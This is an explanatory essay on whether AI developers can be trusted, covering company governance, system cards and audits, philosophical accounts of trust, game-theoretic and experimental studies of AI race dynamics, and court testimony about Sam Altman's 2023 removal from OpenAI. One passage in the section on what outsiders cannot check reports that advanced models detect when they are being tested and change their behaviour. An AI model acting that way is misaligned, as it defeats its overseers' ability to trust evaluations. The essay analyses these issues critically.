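# Bad actors in the AI industry and the problem of trust in AI developers

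## What the public is asked to trust AI developers with

AI developers are the companies that train the advanced models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critics accuse some of these companies, and some of the people who run them, of deceiving the public or taking reckless risks with other people's safety. In a 2025 Pew survey cited in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither this figure nor the companies' assurances establish whether the critics are right, and the companies hold most of the facts that would settle the matter.

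### The companies and their legal forms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come up repeatedly. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook, builds its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta are conventional listed corporations. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, an article for the news site Axios, Olson (2026) counts SpaceX among the top four American AI labs, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

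OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Such companies pledge to balance their shareholders' interests against the public good, which changes what their directors may do. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter in an interview with the Associated Press (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Musk's 2022 offer was so far above what the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

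According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, though it held only 26% of the shares when the company took this form in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the change, believes the most important concession is that directors may consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity.

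Anthropic went public in November 2026 in an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees gain nothing from the share price, elects three of the company's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trustees nominate the seventh, but need the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees can therefore hold the company to its mission only up to a point.

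Both companies have promised to serve humanity, and at each one a handful of directors decide what that means and how much profit to give up for it. The legal form allows the directors to put safety first but does much less to make them do it.

### What outsiders cannot check

A developer usually publishes a system card with each new model, a report on the tests it ran and the risks it knows about. Most leading developers also have a safety framework, a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can read these documents, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that readers cannot learn from them the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds outside the test, or whether someone softened or omitted a bad finding.

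The public also has to trust developers with models that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers often use a model inside their own business before releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment. A model that writes code on the company's own servers could do damage there before any customer used it, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations and not only products on sale. They also want auditors to examine information security. A company can say that its models and its users' data are safe from theft, and outsiders may have no reason to doubt it until a theft becomes public.

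It is also hard for the public to check whether developers keep their promises. If a developer promises to hold back any model that fails a certain test and later releases a model, the public sees the release but not the test result, the argument about it, or who decided it was good enough.

Outside testers mostly work from public information. Those who get more information do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms rarely become public, and the developer has considerable influence over when they test, what they test and what they publish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a developer may publish an honest result and still be wrong about its own model.

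Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a full description of a model's defences would help an attacker and companies have trade secrets to protect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that candour also puts a firm at a disadvantage, since documenting its model's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure. They compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones offer less for all of them, and sellers of good cars lose their reason to sell. On this account, a careful developer gains little from its care because outsiders cannot easily tell it from an imitator.

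Both papers argue for a remedy, audits in one case and certificates in the other, so they may overstate the gap. But the basic point holds regardless, because a reader of a system card cannot tell whether the developer left anything out.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The question of trust arises because outsiders cannot check everything AI developers do. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill put it in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to plain reliance, and the answer bears on what people can reasonably expect of a company.

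Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying on his routine and not on any kindness towards them. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People can also rely on and trust someone at the same time, as when a customer relies on a shopkeeper's interest in profit to keep poison off the shelves, and also trusts him to want his customers unharmed.

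Baier treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has discretion over how to look after it. When B is an AI developer, C can be several things. Users trust the developer with private conversations. Hospitals and power companies, whether or not they are customers, depend on it not to release a dangerous model or let anyone steal it. Legislators depend on it for a truthful account of its test results.

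Other cases fit badly. Anthropic's stated aim in its share filing is to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI, but it is unclear whether humanity ever asked for this. Baier's own example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody asked him to redecorate. Some of the hostility to AI developers is similar. In a September 2026 post that Olson quotes, the technology investor Gavin Baker wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence," an objection that would remain even if those humans were proven to be kind.

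Russell Hardin thought that self-interest could take the place of good will. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he says we trust people because they value their relationship with us and so have their own reasons to take our interests into account. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". The idea describes a company's relationship with its paying customers fairly well, but it fits everyone else rather poorly, since people who never buy anything from the company have no business to withdraw.

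The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry illustrates a further problem with Hardin's account using the example of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him well, but only because he wants them around to daydream about. He keeps the relationship going by serving the interests they can see, while ignoring one that is hidden from them. Similarly, a developer can keep its customers happy for years while neglecting an undisclosed safety risk. Good will is also a problematic test. As the same entry notes, people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any good will toward them, and a well-meaning person may still lack the values that matter to those who depend on him.

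O'Neill shifts attention from trust to trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, and people often trust those who don't deserve it or mistrust what is sound. Savers trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, and parents mistrusted a sound measles vaccine. O'Neill's lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argued that polls therefore show who is trusted but give no useful evidence about who deserves trust. She thinks direct evidence of trustworthiness is scarce for a deep reason, which is that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. People's conduct is also a poor guide to whom they trust when they have no choice. Someone who dislikes AI companies can refuse to use a chatbot but cannot opt out of a cyberattack that a criminal mounts with one.

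Raising trust is therefore the wrong goal. O'Neill's later talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* recommends "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" instead, which means judging particular claims and commitments by the evidence of honesty, competence and reliability behind them. For example, "Did OpenAI run the tests it had promised before this release?" has an answer, even if few people know it, whereas "Is OpenAI trustworthy?" is close to unanswerable. O'Neill also warned that crude measures can make matters worse. A school that the government judges by exam passes has a reason to choose the easier exam, and a developer that the public judges by its published safety scores has a similar reason to choose the easier test.

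The most useful scheme for sorting the evidence comes from management research by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may be superb at training models but poor at securing them. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity means holding to principles that the person trusting it finds acceptable, and is judged partly by whether the party's actions match its words. A firm that pursued profit at all costs would not normally qualify, even if it did so consistently.

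Broken promises cast doubt on a developer's integrity, while security failures mostly cast doubt on its ability. Benevolence is the hardest to observe in a business, because even a purely selfish company would do safety work that pleases customers. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Mayer and colleagues add that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust if outside controls will punish deceit. A law with real penalties can thus protect the public from a developer whose motives are unknown.

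### Three charges and three remedies

In AI policy, "bad actors" usually means malicious users, such as attackers who might turn a model into a weapon. Brundage and colleagues treat that danger as a separate category of risk. Here the term means developers or executives who knowingly deceive others or recklessly expose them to harm. The words "knowingly" and "recklessly" exclude honest mistakes, including expensive ones. The definition concerns how people behave in their jobs, not their private lives or personalities.

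Critics of the industry tend to treat three separate complaints as one. One complaint is that a particular leader is dishonest. To support it, a critic must show that the leader said something false and knew it was false. Critics usually have trouble proving that the leader knew, though emails from the time or colleagues who told the leader the truth beforehand can provide the evidence. If the charge holds, the natural remedy is for the board to replace the leader.

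A different complaint is that an organisation behaves recklessly, even if no one has lied. The evidence would be a pattern across many decisions and several managers, rather than one bad launch. For example, the company might repeatedly go ahead without dealing with serious dangers its staff had reported, or cut testing short to meet launch dates. Replacing the chief executive may not solve the problem if the same committees, bonuses and deadlines remain, so the remedy is to reform the company, for instance by giving its safety staff the power to stop a release.

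The remaining complaint is that incentives would lead anyone running a leading AI company to do much the same, because a developer that slows down loses ground to one that does not. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a version of this argument, writing that the market rewards speed and user engagement, and that a firm that pays for safety teams and careful testing cannot charge more for its product. Similar conduct at several companies with very different leaders would be good evidence for the complaint, especially if some of their founders had set out to be more careful. If one developer made a large sacrifice for safety and its competitors in the same position did not, "anyone would have done it" would begin to look like an excuse. If the complaint is right, dismissing executives changes little, and the remedy is to change the rules for every company at once.

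When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed new AI regulation in September 2026, Baker called him surely sincere but added that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker's view clears Amodei of dishonesty but does not resolve the worry about his incentives. White House adviser David Sacks went further, Olson reports, and dismissed the push for regulation as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit its own firms. If the developers' incentives are the problem, regulation may not remedy it, because rules that the developers helped to write may reflect the same incentives.

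The charges can also all be true of the same company. Competition may reward executives who shade the truth, and those executives may build careless organisations. But each charge needs its own evidence, since proving that competition is fierce, for example, doesn't show that anyone lied.

### How much different kinds of evidence are worth

The weakest evidence is an allegation, an unsworn claim that may come from a rival, a former employee or an anonymous source. It may well be true, and insiders are often the only people who could know. But allegations are easy to make, and the complaint that opens a lawsuit is also an allegation, however official it looks.

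Documents are better because an email or a set of minutes records what people wrote before they knew there would be a dispute. Their usual weakness is that whoever releases them chooses which ones to release.

Sworn testimony ranks higher because lying under oath is a crime and because the other side's lawyers can question the witness, including about what a document meant. But memory fades, and witnesses have interests. If a witness's testimony conflicts with a message they wrote at the time, the message may deserve more weight.

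Above testimony comes the independent audit, in which an outside body examines non-public information and reports what it finds. How much an audit proves depends on the access. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice in AI, and at that level the auditor still leans heavily on what the company provides. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Independence matters as much as access. Anthropic has suggested METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, and Olson reports that sceptics object to financial and personal ties between the two. (That objection is itself an allegation, from people Olson does not name.)

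The strongest support for a claim is an official finding by a court or regulator that can compel evidence and has heard both sides. Such findings are rare and narrow. A judge who dismisses a case because the claimant sued too late has not decided whether the claimant was right, and a company that settles has usually admitted nothing. Companies' replies should be judged by the same standard as the accusations against them. A denial in a press statement carries about as much weight as an unsworn accusation, and either carries more if someone produces supporting records or repeats it under oath.

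## Models and experiments on competition and safety

In race dynamics, competing developers give up safety for speed because they expect that their rivals may do so. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry with different people in charge to see whether those people would behave better, so they test this mechanism by reducing a race to a few rules and working out how competitors with no particular vices would act. Game theorists have studied AI this way since at least 2013, and more recently they have put paid volunteers and AI models into the same kind of race.

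### The leader and the runner-up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

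A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the strongest has some lead over the runner-up. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, because it only profits if its AI works, but it has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − lead, so winning is worth at most s − lead to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), since the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. The runner-up will therefore stay behind as long as

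s − lead ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is the smaller of lead/e and 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would prefer that to the expected payoff of 0.25 it gets by losing. The leader therefore takes this risk even though it would much rather be careful, neither team wants a disaster, and nobody has lied.

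This is only partial evidence that incentives can produce recklessness without bad character, because enmity (e) is itself a motive. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader is completely safe if e is 0.2 or less and only 20% safe if e is 1. Some enmity is commercial, since a company that loses in a winner-take-all market will lose its investment. But some may be personal. An executive who cannot bear to see a particular rival win has a high e that a replacement might not share.

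Sharing the winnings should help if enmity is the problem. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half and regard money going to those causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. In the example above, effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. But the promise has to be credible, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying it.

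The number of teams also affects the risk. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams with full enmity and 83% for five. At an enmity of 0.5, the risks are 42% and 67%.

Their strangest result is that more information can increase the risk. When capability ranges from 0 to 2 instead, and there are two teams with full enmity, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This weakens the case for AI companies being more open about their progress, although later work, discussed below, suggests the opposite.

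### When cutting corners pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds. In each round, two firms share a market worth b, and each chooses to be SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe firm pays a cost c. An unsafe firm avoids this cost, works s times as fast (s here stands for speed, not safety) and takes a correspondingly larger share of the market. But with probability p, others find out about its conduct and it earns nothing that round. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game and attributes this loss to customers rejecting the product because of safety concerns.

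The firm in the row earns:

| | Rival is SAFE | Rival is UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | b/2 − c | (1 − p)b/(s + 1) + pb − c |
| **UNSAFE** | (1 − p)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p²)b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. If nobody ever finds out that a firm is unsafe (p = 0), a firm facing a safe rival earns 1 by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.6 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe. The firm therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does.

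A firm with a safe rival does best by being safe too once 2.4(1 − p) is no more than 1, which requires the probability of detection, p, to be at least 0.58. If the rival is unsafe, the threshold is lower, about 0.43, because the safe firm gets the whole market whenever the rival is caught. So in a single round, two safe firms will stay safe only if outsiders detect more than half of all corner-cutting. Outsiders who rely on what developers choose to publish seem unlikely to detect that much. Better detection, or a fine on top of the lost income, would strengthen the incentive to be safe even if the firms' character stayed the same.

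The full game adds a large prize at the end and a probability r that a firm that is always unsafe loses everything. When the prize is close, it is much larger than the income from each round. Two safe firms then share it, while two unsafe firms reach it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − r. Both firms are therefore better off being safe when s(1 − r) is less than 1. If s = 1.5, this is true for any r above one third.

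But an unsafe firm racing a safe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and find that safe conduct prevails only when r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. When r is between 33% and 78%, every firm would do better if all were safe, but they end up unsafe.

Han and colleagues think that when the chance of disaster is below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone and rules against it would do harm. This conclusion seems much too strong for AI, because "everyone" includes only the racers, even in the version of the model where a setback spreads to others. A 30% chance of disaster may be a reasonable gamble for a firm that could win the prize but a terrible one for a bystander.

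When the prize in the race is far away, income from each round matters more, and safe firms generally do better. A company's beliefs about timing can therefore affect its conduct as much as its ethics do, and an executive who sincerely thinks the prize is near has more reason to cut corners.

### What people did in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

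Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant's company. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The payoffs in each round were those given above for p = 0, so the unsafe choice always paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

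Only players who won or tied the race risked a "setback", which wiped out their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by the maximum probability, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices (from round two) | Expected earnings each if both always chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
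| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each at every risk level. In the 90% risk group, that was almost nine times what two players who always chose unsafe could expect, yet players in that group chose unsafe more than half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance. They expected safer play at 90% than at 60% but found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing the early results. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in that group, though the difference in the analysed sample was only just statistically significant.

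The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In one of the simpler statistical models, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each extra step of lead was associated with a drop of about a quarter in the odds of an unsafe choice, but only after a round in which both players had been safe. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the model omits the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, those further ahead took more risk. The data give much stronger support to the idea that players copy their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that this is also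 a correlation, because each choice depends on everything that has already happened in the race.

A more basic problem is that every player had a rival. Without a comparison group that played alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Even players with no interest in winning had a reason to choose unsafe, since it paid more in every round. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and people's willingness to gamble with their own £2 prize is weak evidence of whether they would endanger strangers.

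It is unclear how well these players represent a company's board. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were from South Africa. They earned £2 plus a bonus of at most £5, had two minutes for each decision, and never learned who their rival was. Directors have weeks to decide, legal advice and a public reputation, and they would have to live with the consequences of a disaster. But they also answer to shareholders and often stand to gain or lose a great deal of money, so it is not obvious that they would be more careful. Students, the usual subjects of laboratory experiments, would raise the same doubts. The percentages should not be applied to companies, though the tendency to match a rival's risk-taking might apply and has some support from older research. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments on contests in which people often took bigger risks when the winner took most of the prize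 or when their chances were poor, although the results depended on the details of the rules.

### Same payoffs, different conduct

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

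This is weak evidence of strategic reasoning. In a separate check on a small open model, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These scores also don't show which company's products are safer, let alone which company is safer.

The spread is still informative because the payoffs were identical throughout. The human players varied just as widely. At each level of risk, their individual rates of unsafe play covered nearly the whole possible range, though some of that variation came from luck in who their rivals were. In races of three to five players, Pham and colleagues also changed how they described the company's executive to the model. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose the unsafe option 6% of the time under the most cautious descriptions and 63% under the boldest. Describing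 an executive in a prompt is not the same as giving the model a personality, but the description should have made no difference if incentives alone determined its choices.

The experiments give some support to the claim that a race encourages risk-taking, but somewhat less to the claim that anyone in that position would have done the same.

### One reckless competitor

The experiment's payoffs also show how a single careless company can change what the others do. Among players in the 60% group who are always safe or always unsafe, a player facing a safe rival can expect 59 units by being safe and 48.6 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, the player can expect 5.4 units by being safe and 27.2 by being unsafe. Two careful companies therefore have no reason to change, but if a careless company replaces one of them, the other does better by being unsafe, even though its values and the rules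 of the game haven't changed.

Even at a maximum risk of 90%, the always-unsafe reply to an unsafe rival scores slightly higher, at 6.8 against 5.4. A cleverer reply in that case is to stay half a step behind on purpose and let the rival face the setback alone. Real companies may not have that option, since a serious AI disaster would also harm whoever came second.

More competitors make a reckless one more likely. If every company independently had a 10% chance of being reckless, a careful company would face at least one reckless rival 10% of the time in a two-company race and 34% of the time in a five-company race. Han and colleagues find that with more companies racing and the prize close, the range of risks at which companies voluntarily stay safe disappears, because one unsafe company can take the prize from the rest.

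In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a newcomer can lower the leader's safety without being reckless or winning, because that safety depends on the leader's gap to the runner-up. If a new company cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.05 and enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

Cimpeanu and colleagues dropped the assumption that every firm competes equally with every other. When a few firms had many connections and most had few, unsafe conduct became less common under nearly all the conditions they tried. They suggest that regulators could focus on a few influential firms and let the effect spread.

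According to the reckless-rival argument, holding back achieves nothing if someone worse will build the technology anyway. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to go faster, and Anthropic used a version of it to justify dropping its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards were inadequate. The argument is sometimes correct, but it can only excuse a response to a rival's conduct, and every company in a race can describe its own moves as responses. To judge the excuse, an outsider would need to know what the rival had done at the time and whether the company had helped start the race.

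### Whether rivals can hold back

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competition between firms to build artificial general intelligence. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, meaning that the danger outweighs the hoped-for profit. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed.

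Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with coordination in a model of the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used for research, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. Each lab races partly for the prize and partly because it bears only some of the danger its speed creates.

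The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the labs' sensitivity to the prize until they raced at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows only that competition could explain such a pace.

Its comparisons between policies are more useful. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026 will slow anyone down, because it commits six leading AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop.

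*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a more hopeful model. Two firms watch each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range in which a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5%, which is small but enough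 to make a purely profit-seeking firm race.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other rather than on their incentives, which complicates the charge that incentives are to blame. Those expectations depend partly on whether the firms' leaders have kept their word before. A chief executive with a record of broken promises could make restraint impossible even when both companies would have preferred it.

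Secrecy has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that cannot see a rival's internal models until it deploys them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before the other reacts, and in much of the middle range restraint survives only if the delay is short. This is the opposite of the earlier finding that information is dangerous. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when they see a rival abandon restraint. Real developers often revise their plans, so the newer model is probably the better guide on this point.

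It still measures danger by the profits the firms themselves would lose. A company with little to lose might treat a risk as low even if the public would consider it intolerable.

### Assumptions behind the models

Most of these models assume that safety slows a company down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability. The conclusion that competition erodes safety therefore follows partly from that assumption, and it is weaker where the same work makes a product both safer and better. Customers who pay for an AI system that follows instructions reliably, for instance, are already paying for something close to safety.

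There are also few customers who value safety for its own sake. In the one-round game of Han and colleagues, two safe firms each take in 2 before costs. If nobody caught corner-cutting, each firm would need to earn another 1.4 from being safe, a premium of 70%, to have no incentive to cut corners. If outsiders caught 30% of corner-cutting, the required premium would fall to 34%. Some hospitals or banks might pay that much, but few people using a free chatbot would.

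The single prize is another simplification. AI companies have made money in second or third place, and the lead has changed hands. If coming second is profitable, enmity is lower and the leader can be more cautious. The assumption fits better if one company could gain a permanent lead, as some executives believe, and that belief may be enough to produce the race.

Participants in the experiment could also see their accumulated risk on the screen, whereas AI companies disagree enormously about how dangerous their models are. If several companies have honest but different estimates of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to go first and put pressure on the others. That could lead to a very dangerous decision even if no one is a bad actor in the sense used here.

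In these models, an unsafe firm may lose its own winnings but never has to compensate anyone else. The models therefore probably exaggerate the temptation to neglect safety wherever courts can make a company pay for the harm it does. Courts cannot do this after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts themselves.

Finally, the players cannot lie. The probability that others find out about unsafe conduct is set in advance, but a real company can lower it by withholding a test result or misleading its own board.

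## Court testimony and internal documents about OpenAI's leadership

A chief executive who misleads the board disables one of the main internal checks on a company. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors accused Sam Altman of something close to this and dismissed him. He returned within days, but several former colleagues repeated the accusation under oath in 2026. The public record on Altman is fuller than that on any other AI executive, although the court that heard the testimony never decided whether he had lied.

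### The dismissal and the return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost the chairmanship. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, from a research centre at Georgetown University. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

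The directors had the power to dismiss Altman because their nonprofit board controlled the business, but they lacked the staff's support. Brockman resigned, and Good Morning America reported that nearly all 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department. Altman returned to his job four days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

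Sutskever had helped to organise the dismissal, but he too signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He later testified that he signed it to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In giving that reason, he did not retract what he had told the other directors about Altman. The staff letter is also poor evidence on the original charge, because few signatories can have known what Altman had told the board, and all of them had jobs to lose if the company collapsed.

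### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

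WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal holds him to a low standard, since a board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss. WilmerHale also concluded that the November statement accurately described the board's reasons, so it evidently accepted that the directors believed Altman had not been candid. OpenAI did not disclose whether the lawyers thought the directors were right. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that the company published a summary and not the report.

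WilmerHale had far better access than most outsiders get, and its findings deserve more weight than a press statement. But its client was a committee of the board. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, sat on that committee and had become a director only after Altman's reinstatement. Sutskever later said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary who served with him. He added that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

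### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion and both men to be removed from their jobs. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

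Musk's lawyers made Altman's honesty central to their case, although neither legal claim was that he was a liar. While cross-examining Altman, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, cited eight witnesses who had said that Altman misled or lied to people, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. The eight included Musk, Murati, Sutskever and Toner.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave the most detailed evidence, partly because he answered questions at length before the trial. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a reader posted on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's independent directors asked him in 2023 for screenshots to support concerns he had raised with them. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He thought the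 appropriate response was "termination". He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and did not tell Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

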